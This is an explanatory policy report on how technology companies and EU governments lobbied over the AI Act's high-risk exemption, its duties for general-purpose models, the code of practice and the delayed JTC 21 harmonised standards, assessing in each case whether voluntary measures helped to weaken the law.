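After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, companies knew which duties they faced and could ask for changes to particular articles. Most of the drafts and some of the papers that companies sent to officials are public, so anyone can compare what the companies asked for with what they got.

Lobbying for a weaker law counts as pre-emption only if a voluntary measure helps to weaken it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties for the models behind chatbots. The final Act provided for a code of practice and also imposed binding duties.

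### What the lobbying records contain

Organisations that lobby EU institutions can sign up to the EU's Transparency Register, a public database where they declare their budgets, staff and the topics they lobby on. The register also lists their meetings with commissioners, commissioners' private offices and the heads of Commission departments, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025).

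Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, use the register to add up the digital industry's lobbying spending. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives their totals as €97 million for 2021, €113 million for 2023 and €151 million for 2025. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the number of full-time technology lobbyists rose from 699 in 2023 to 890 in 2025. These figures cover every digital subject, from privacy to competition, and are not broken down to give AI's share. But the two groups found that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

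Companies fill in the register themselves, and nobody can fine them for a wrong entry. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes a complaint that the two groups made in 2025 about doubtful entries from all industries. The complaint led to corrections totalling €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was spending that companies had left out. The rest consisted of figures that companies reduced and entries that disappeared. The errors the groups caught had therefore mostly overstated lobbying spending, though the groups suspect that many companies still declare too little.

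Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings about AI in the records that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) publish, which the Parltrack project had collected. It included every meeting whose title or subject field mentioned AI, in any language, and sorted the lobbyists by type. The first count is in Schyns's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), and the later ones are in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

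| Who met lobbyists about AI | Period | Meetings | Share with companies and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs | 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% |
| MEPs | January to 12 October 2023 | 277 | 67% |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, up to the autumn | 97 | 87% |

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the Commission share for 2023 at 78 per cent, perhaps because it added the last months of the year or sorted the visitors differently.

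These counts omit many meetings. At the time, only the MEPs leading work on a law had to publish their meetings, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group recorded none on AI. Parliament has since extended the duty to all members, but it covers only scheduled meetings, and Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that almost a hundred members had published nothing. The duty also doesn't cover assistants' meetings, although one assistant told Schyns that assistants and advisers do the drafting. The biggest gap is in the Council, where governments made the most important push against rules for chatbot models and diplomats did not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists at all.

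Position papers are better evidence of influence than meetings, because a reader can compare them with the drafts. The Commission and the Swedish government released many of them in response to freedom-of-information requests, which cannot be used to get papers from individual MEPs. Meta's paper was a 134-page table that showed the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of dozens of articles, with Meta's own wording in a fourth column.

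### The exemption in Article 6

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every system for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or policing, as high-risk. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to treat all AI systems used in employment this way without looking at each case. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, objected to classifying biometric categorisation as high-risk. OpenAI made a narrower request in a paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022 and that TIME published in 2023. It argued that software for drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then selects from, should not count as high-risk, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

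Legislators then narrowed the category in steps.

| Text | When a listed system escapes the high-risk rules | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Never | Nobody needs to |
| Council, December 2022 | Its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to cause significant risk | The provider |
| Parliament, June 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm | The provider notifies an authority, which has three months to object |
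| Final Act, 2024 | It meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | The provider, who must record the reasons and register the system |

Microsoft welcomed Parliament's version but opposed having to notify authorities. It proposed that companies assess their systems internally and show the assessment to authorities on request, arguing that the authorities lacked the staff to handle notifications. During the final negotiations the Commission suggested a "filter" with three conditions, which providers would apply to their own systems. More than a hundred civil society organisations objected that a company could "unilaterally decide whether or not" the law applied to it. Parliament's lawyers also criticised the filter for leaving producers wide room to classify their own systems. Negotiators adjusted the filter and agreed on it in principle in late October 2023.

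Under the final Article 6, a listed system is exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares an assessment that a person then makes. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A program that copies details from CVs into a standard form would probably be exempt, while one that ranks applicants by personal characteristics would not. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show its reasons to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the provider, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can face a fine.

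This clearly weakened the text. Microsoft got most of what it had asked for, because no authority has to review a system before sale, although authorities and campaigners can use the public register entry to find doubtful claims. Perrigo quotes Daniel Leufer of Access Now as saying that an exemption added after OpenAI's paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

But legislators had their own reasons to want what the companies were asking for. The 2021 rule was so broad that, read literally, it could have required risk management and a pre-sale assessment for a program that only tidied up application forms. The US government had also complained in September 2022 that the criteria for high-risk systems were unclear. Some exemption was therefore likely even without OpenAI or Microsoft. Their lobbying probably had more effect on who decides whether a system is exempt, which was also what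 civil society objected to most. No code or industry ethics body seems to have played any role in this change.

### General-purpose models in the drafts, 2021 to 2023

The Commission left general-purpose AI out of its proposal. According to minutes that Schyns obtained, it saw no need for a definition "as only high-risk use is regulated". A company that built a CV-screening tool on another company's language model would have had to comply, but the model's developer would have had no duties under the Act.

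The first Council compromise text, in November 2021, introduced general-purpose AI, and in 2022 the French presidency proposed requirements for it that were lighter than the high-risk rules. Google told the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to the developers of the models, and wrote in July 2022 that some of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. A letter from BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft created in 1988, urged the EU to reject the proposals. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance said that large technology companies had asked small firms to sign the letter. The alliance advised its members not to sign because the duties would fall on them if the proposals were rejected.

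OpenAI's paper of September 2022 was part of this campaign. The company had met Commission officials in June, when three of its employees told them they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In the paper, OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also described its safety measures at length, including a ban on images of specific individuals, notices telling users that they were dealing with an AI, and work on tools to detect AI-made images. OpenAI called this approach "industry-leading" and worried that the proposed wording would still classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk.

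Leufer read this as "trust us to self-regulate". He was largely right, because OpenAI was presenting voluntary measures as a reason for a lighter legal duty, which is what critics accuse industry ethics bodies of doing. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 no longer included the amendment. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said of OpenAI. But Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same. The largest group in Parliament, the centre-right EPP, also opposed making such systems high-risk, and one of its negotiators, Axel Voss, said this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". OpenAI's paper may have helped, but there is no evidence that Parliament would have kept the amendment without it.

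In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, the Council agreed that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but not for at least a year and a half, after the Commission had worked out how. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and MEPs recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, more than in any other month that year. Microsoft sent members of its ethics team to see the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who said they argued for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones.

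Parliament's final position dropped the high-risk label and created duties for developers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Developers would have had to show that they had identified reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have had to make clear that a machine had produced it and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data. These duties were lighter than those in the March proposal, but the Commission's 2021 text had not covered foundation models at all.

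In May 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the European commissioner Thierry Breton announced an AI Pact, under which companies would follow rules voluntarily until the law applied. Parliament adopted binding duties a few weeks later, so the pact did not convince MEPs that a law was unnecessary.

That autumn the negotiators discussed putting the most capable models in a separate tier with regular outside checks. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier. Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that Microsoft had inside information, because Microsoft's paper was dated 13 October, four days before the press first reported the plan. That is plausible, though companies had been discussing the idea for weeks. Google, for example, had written in early September that the law should focus on the most capable models,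 and only when they were used for high-risk purposes.

### "Mandatory self-regulation": the paper of November 2023

France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own to compete with the American ones. The two that stood out, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had excellent access to their governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and lobbied for it. As minister he had said that Europe needed more regulation, but in 2023 he wrote that the foundation model rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter against the rules from 150 companies. He also held shares in Mistral, although France's transparency authority had forbidden him to own shares in technology companies or to lobby his former colleagues, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and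 state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its papers, the company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and the German government adopted the same position.

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a "non-paper", or informal diplomatic proposal. The three governments welcomed the Act as a whole but argued that it should regulate the uses of AI, because that is where the risks lie. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. They suggested that the codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced a voluntary code for AI developers a few weeks earlier.

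The mandatory part was small. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document that describes a model in a standard way. It would cover, for example, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), intended uses, known limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The contents would follow best practice among developers. A new European body might help write guidelines and check the cards.

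Enforcement would have been slow. If a developer left the bias results off a model's card, another company could report this to the European body, which would make the suspected breach public, but the developer would not be fined. The EU could introduce sanctions only after an observation period of unstated length, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules and failed to put things right. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of sanctions. The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", so the most powerful models would have had no extra duties.

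This is the best evidence on the use test for any part of the AI Act. Three governments, including those of the EU's two largest member states, offered voluntary codes as the alternative to binding rules. But the code they cited came from other governments, through the G7, and the companies mainly contributed the practice of writing model cards. Researchers at Google had proposed such cards in a 2019 paper, and the Partnership on AI had spent years promoting similar documentation through ABOUT ML. The governments could point to these good documentation practices even though the people who developed them had not offered them as a replacement for law.

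### Why the proposal failed in part

Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes an unnamed Parliament official who called the paper "a declaration of war". Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the issue, and no text could pass without Parliament's approval. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that Parliament's co-lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, said on 15 November that one way out might be to leave the details to a later body and to implementing acts, but that he did not want to delegate them.

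The three governments also had strong bargaining power. The Council votes on such laws by qualified majority, and a minority can block one if it includes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had well over 40 per cent between them and needed only one more ally. Elections to Parliament were due in June 2024, so a long stalemate could have stopped the Act from passing, which neither side wanted. They reached a compromise in December after about 36 hours of talks.

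| The three governments' proposal | The final Act |
|---|---|
| No binding rules for the models themselves | Rejected. All developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data |
| Codes of conduct | Kept in another role, as "codes of practice" that developers can use to show they meet the binding duties |
| Model cards | Kept and made binding, as documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model |
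| No second tier | Rejected. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft |
| No sanctions at first | Kept in part. The duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026 |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Corporate Europe Observatory thought in early 2024 that only GPT-4 had passed that mark. Many models have since. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model is in the upper tier. That helped Mistral, which had given away its first models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

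Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for the large technology companies, because most of the duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, no longer applied to most models. Whether that is right depends on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. On an invented scale of duties on model developers, the Commission's 2021 proposal might score 0, Parliament's June 2023 position 80 and the final Act 50, while the companies might have wanted 10. By the Schneider and Baltz formula, the companies would then have gained 30 measured from Parliament's position but lost 30 measured from the 2021 proposal. Parliament's position is the better baseline for judging what the lobbying of late 2023 achieved, and the 2021 proposal is better for judging whether companies escaped regulation. But Parliament's version never had the Council's support, so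 some of its duties would have been lost in any negotiation.

We also can't tell how far the governments acted for the companies. Stanislas Polu, who founded the French AI company Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that an idea he had put forward one week became a state announcement the next. But ministers who wanted a national AI champion had their own reasons to protect one, and a German ministry memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media interest.

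### Writing the code of practice

The Act left the details of the new duties to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. Under Article 56, the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, may invite model providers to help draw it up, while campaign groups, academics and other companies "may support the process". The Act therefore gave providers a special role in the drafting.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. More than 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and the office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, researched with LobbyControl. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

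Model providers attended their own workshops with the chairs. Nearly half of the providers on the reported invitation list were American. The other 350 or so organisations joined working groups and large plenary meetings online. They submitted questions in advance through a website where others could vote for them, and officials usually took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. The office had promised them minutes of the provider workshops, but several said they never received any. Civil society did not get its own workshop until after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

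Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but a company that can discuss a clause with its drafters has more influence than a campaign group with one vote on a list of questions. The large companies also had more staff to read drafts at short notice.

The consultants who ran the process also had ties to the companies. Wavestone, the lead contractor, received a partner award from Microsoft at the end of 2024, and CEPS, a Brussels think tank in the same consortium, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. According to people who dealt with them, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties were "not illegal" and did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest,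 but could be politically problematic.

### What changed between drafts

The second draft divided risks into two lists. Developers of the most powerful models had to assess the "systemic risks" on the first list, which included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination", but only had to consider those on the second. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the chairs to move discrimination to the second list, and the chairs did so in the third draft. Developers would then have to assess it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

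The order of events fits the claim that the companies caused this change, and their identical wording suggests coordination. The chairs may also have had a legal reason for it, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and small, old models can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have kept discrimination on the first list and stayed within the Act.

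The fiercest lobbying was over copyright. The earlier drafts would have required companies to check that datasets bought or copied from others respected copyright. The third draft required them only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, dropped the measure on other people's datasets but restored the ban on infringing uses, which companies must write into their terms of use. It also required technical safeguards against copying protected works. In the safety chapter, the chairs named four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Discrimination was not one of them, but developers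 must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The companies did not win every point. The final code still requires outside experts to evaluate the most powerful models. Developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A code written by the companies alone would probably have left the requirement out.

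### Who signed, and what a signature brings

The Commission's first list, in August 2025, had 26 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

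A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives, and the code will matter less once such a standard exists for these models. The Commission promised signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork, and said that in the first year it would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

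Companies could therefore pressure the chairs by threatening not to sign. One civil society participant said that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a massive waste of resources", so the chairs had to give them enough to make them sign. But this threat was weaker than it had been with the W3C's Do Not Track text, because a website that ignored that signal faced no legal duty.

### The critics and the replies

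Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from the first three drafts that the companies had used their privileged access to get a much weaker code. Shortly before the final version came out, Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who had long worked for the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a think tank, argued in Tech Policy Press that American companies were weakening the code. Oueslati later co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, which warns that leaving so much to providers' discretion could dilute the rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also finds, however, that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, a subject to which the Act itself gives little attention, so the code makes the law more demanding there in practice.

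The Commission did not answer the two campaign groups' questions before the groups published. When it released the final code, it stressed that independent experts had written it with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including small companies, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society. The chairs had said the third draft was streamlined and took account of comments on the second. Neither statement addresses the complaint that providers had better access than everybody else. The best defence of that access is Article 56, which specifically mentions inviting providers to take part. The chairs also needed technical information that only those companies had.

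In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause the Act for two years, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned, even though the code had come out ten weeks late. That November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The year of leniency for signatories of the code has ended, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. After four months, no completed case shows how much signing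 the code helps a developer, or whether refusing to sign has hurt Meta.

### The score sheet for the Act and the code

| Test | The Act: Article 6 exemption | The Act: general-purpose models | The code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect | For: the 2021 proposal covered every listed system | Partly: Parliament wanted broad duties, but the Council had not agreed | For: the duties were already law |
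| Control | Against: legislators wrote the exemption, and no industry body took part | Partly: G7 governments wrote the code that the three governments cited, though model cards came from industry | Partly: independent chairs wrote the text, but providers had their own workshops and could refuse to sign |
| Use | Against: companies argued that many listed systems were harmless, and legislators cited no code | For: three governments proposed codes in place of binding rules | Against: the code explains binding duties, and no official is known to have cited it as a reason to cut them |
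| Change | For: exempt systems have far fewer duties | Partly: most models have fewer duties than Parliament wanted but more than the Commission proposed | Partly: the chairs softened the parts on discrimination and copyright, but the Act's duties and dates did not change |
| Alternatives | Against: a rule this broad would probably have gained an exemption anyway | Partly: Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied directly, and ministers wanted national champions | Unknown: the chairs may have had legal reasons for the same changes |

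## Did late standards delay the AI Act?

The code of practice for general-purpose models came out ten weeks late, but the duties it explains still applied on the planned date. The technical standards for high-risk systems were delayed much longer, and lawmakers postponed the date when the high-risk duties would apply. They gave the late standards as a reason in the law itself, so there is little doubt that the lateness mattered. It is harder to establish whether companies caused the standards to be late.

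### From the first request to the new dates

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, two months after the Commission proposed the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight, by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text of the Act |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
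| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a fast track |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| July 2026 | The Omnibus becomes law |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears, on quality management |

The request and deadline dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. That page also gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Omnibus was adopted, which cannot be right because Parliament and the Council took their final votes in June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July in the Official Journal and entered into force on 27 July.

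Under the October 2025 fast track, a draft that passes its public enquiry can be published without a separate final vote. CEN and CENELEC also planned to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, without waiting to see whether these measures worked.

In that proposal, the Commission tied the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The Annex III rules would have applied six months after the Commission declared that enough standards or other help was available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The rules for products under Annex I would have applied 12 months after the declaration, and no later than 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

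The change removed an incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's version, a month lost in JTC 21 could have postponed the law by a month, up to the limit, so a company that wanted the law later would have had a reason to work slowly. With fixed dates, the company gains nothing by delaying unless lawmakers move the dates again. But Parliament and the Council chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed, so the rules will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

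In recital 40, lawmakers justified the new dates by "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance". They also cited delays in setting up national authorities and the cost of keeping the old date.

By postponing the high-risk rules, the Omnibus also exempts more systems from them. The rules don't cover a system that is already on the market when they start to apply, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. In recital 39, lawmakers explained that one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a CV-screening program in November 2027 can therefore still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, which would have applied from the first sale under the old date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Developers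 update most software often, so many of these exemptions may not last, but a product that changes little can stay exempt long after the sixteen-month delay ends.

### How JTC 21 writes a standard

JTC 21 has five working groups, and each text is drafted by one of them, usually starting from material its members bring. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies at this stage, and that those who already have a policy can frame the discussion. Members try to reach consensus, and the group's convenor judges whether they have.

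A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee", and the national bodies then vote. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, which can join the discussions but not vote.

National committees therefore matter a great deal, and companies are well represented on them. In France, industry makes up more than half of the AI committee and civil society 4 per cent. In the UK, whose standards body still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, two of the 89 committee members come from civil society. The Dutch committee has 52 listed members, 30 of them from industry. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but they can get round this. "You can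 abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one JTC 21 expert said.

Big companies can also make the same point through experts from several countries. Another expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, and said "they all have the same line manager". Dornier, formerly of BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment made by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

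Outsiders can see little of this. The code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part or who they work for. Minutes and working documents stay on an internal platform, where the list of members shows only which national body appointed each expert. The public can read JTC 21's website and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers in early 2026. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns readers not to treat it as the official position of the bodies it quotes.

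The Commission makes the last check. Its officials ask, among other things, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether two testers would get the same result. After the Commission lists a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, but the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

### The charge that private bodies make the law

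The technology law scholars Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the Commission proposed the Act. They argued that the standards bodies would do the real rule-making, because the Act's requirements are broad and the standards would spell them out. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Consumer groups struggle to take part in their work, and Parliament cannot veto the standards they produce.

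Under Article 9 of the Act, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be acceptable. Suppose a CV-screening program rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men. Lawmakers did not say how large a gap is acceptable. A standards committee could set a figure, but it is more likely to list steps for finding and reducing the gap. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, said that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Shrishak objects that a company could take every step without removing the harm.

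In the system's defence, nobody has to use a harmonised standard, and the Commission can refuse to list a bad one. The Commission did reject an international standard that many companies wanted JTC 21 to use, so its review is more than a formality. But it can only reject or comment on a text. Under the rules on standardisation, it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the text follows the law.

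Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried about what private bodies would write into the standards. The Omnibus showed that slow drafting is a problem too. Lawmakers had left the detail to a committee they did not control, and when the standards were late, they had to decide what to do with a law that still lacked that detail.

### Two counts of who takes part

Companies could hardly have slowed the committee without a strong presence in it. The two available counts appear to contradict each other.

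Corporate Europe Observatory's LinkedIn sample of 143 people divides as follows.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The first two rows show the industry majority that the Commission acknowledged in January 2025. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reported more than 200 registered experts but gave no breakdown.

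Thirteen months later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. It said that a questionnaire JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025 showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be honest, because much depends on who counts as "independents". Corporate Europe Observatory put consultants on the corporate side because they may work for companies and need not say who their clients are. A self-employed consultant who fills in a questionnaire may well choose "independent". If the 29 "others" are mostly officials and the like, the non-industry side of the sample has 65 people, or 45 per cent. Counting seven of the 24 consultants as non-industry would raise it to 72 out of 143, a bare majority, and counting all of them would raise it to 62 per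 cent.

The two counts also covered different people. Consultants have good reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. Campaigners may have been more eager than company engineers to answer a questionnaire from a task group chaired by a trade unionist. The committee's membership had probably also changed by the time of the questionnaire. Outsiders can't check any of this, because the results are on the internal platform and the Commission says it holds no official statistics.

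Neither count measures who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards and at most five write them. The working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important subjects, is convened by someone from Small Business Standards, the EU-funded organisation for small firms. A critic who blames large companies for delays in that group has to explain how they caused those delays under that convenor.

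### Why the drafts were late

The timetable was unrealistic from the start. A European standard commonly takes about three years, and the Commission asked JTC 21 to cover ten subjects in 23 months. Lawmakers published the final Act nine months before the first deadline, and the updated request then allowed about two more months. The Commission could answer that JTC 21 had existed since 2021 and knew roughly what the Act would require, because the subjects of the high-risk articles had not changed. Even so, an honest and well-staffed committee would probably have missed these deadlines.

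JTC 21 also lost time in a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the international bodies to prioritise cooperation on shared standards, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's standards are direct adoptions of international ones. An expert who sat on both the European and the international AI committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement. The same Microsoft employee edited both the international and the European texts.

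The objection was that risk means different things in 42001 and the Act. In 42001 it means risk to the organisation, so a recruitment software company could list discrimination against applicants as a threat to its reputation and weigh it against expected sales. Under the Act, the risk that counts is harm to the applicants' health, safety or rights. The international standards also contain many recommendations and few requirements, and only requirements help to give a presumption of conformity. The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 decided to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and replacing the rest. Work on quality management began only after more than a year of argument.

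The fight over 42001 explains less about why the standards were late than it seems to. If it had been the main cause, the quality management standard should have come out last, but it came out first. The standards on the other subjects were still unfinished in October 2026.

The Commission's demands for quality also slowed the work. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their amount of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. These were serious faults to find so late, but a standard that failed the final review would have been useless.

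A shortage of experts with time to do the work may also have delayed the standards. Experts or their employers generally pay for travel and hotels. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi called collecting comments while taking an active part in meetings a full-time job, and an expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only one part. If at most five people in a national committee write anything, one illness or change of job can hold up a draft. This explanation fits the fast track, which gave the most delayed drafts to a few active experts.

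### Did companies go slow on purpose?

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suggested that large technology companies may have wanted the delay, because they prefer to keep standards at the international level, where they have more influence. A consensus process makes delay easy, because a participant can keep raising questions, asking for more rounds of comments or reopening definitions, and each request will look reasonable on its own.

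The fight over 42001 counts against this theory. The companies that supposedly wanted delay were pushing for a text that was finished by the end of 2023. Had JTC 21 adopted it unchanged, the quality management standard could have been ready well before the first deadline, though it would have required less of companies than the Act does. The companies' opponents caused the delay by refusing a weak standard. Companies could still have used slowness as a bargaining tool, hoping that a Commission short of time would eventually accept the international text, but if they did, the plan failed.

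Late standards could also hurt companies, which get no presumption of conformity without harmonised standards. Makers of certain regulated products may assess their own AI only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, that cover all the high-risk requirements. Otherwise, they must pay an outside assessor. Late standards help such a company only if lawmakers also postpone the law, and nobody could be sure of that before the end of 2025.

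Lateness alone is therefore weak evidence of intent, about as weak as the fact that companies fund most ethics bodies. The standards would probably have been late even if no company had tried to delay them. Better evidence would be minutes showing that the same few companies reopened settled points or submitted hundreds of minor comments just before a deadline. If such minutes exist, they are on the platform that outsiders can't use. The interviewees may have seen things that justify their suspicion, but no published account identifies a company, a meeting and an act of obstruction.

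### The letters asking for a pause

Companies also openly asked for a delay. CCIA Europe, a lobby association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called for a pause in June 2025. In the July letter, Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI and other European companies asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models.

These letters are evidence of lobbying, not of pre-emption by a standards body. The companies asked directly for the law to be delayed, and did not need a seat on JTC 21 to do so. The Commission first refused any pause, then proposed one that November for the high-risk rules only.

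The Commission may simply have given in to pressure and used the missing standards as an excuse. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules that September. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had told ministers in June, before the companies sent their July letter, that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready. By September JTC 21 had missed its second deadline, and a delay had become much easier to defend.

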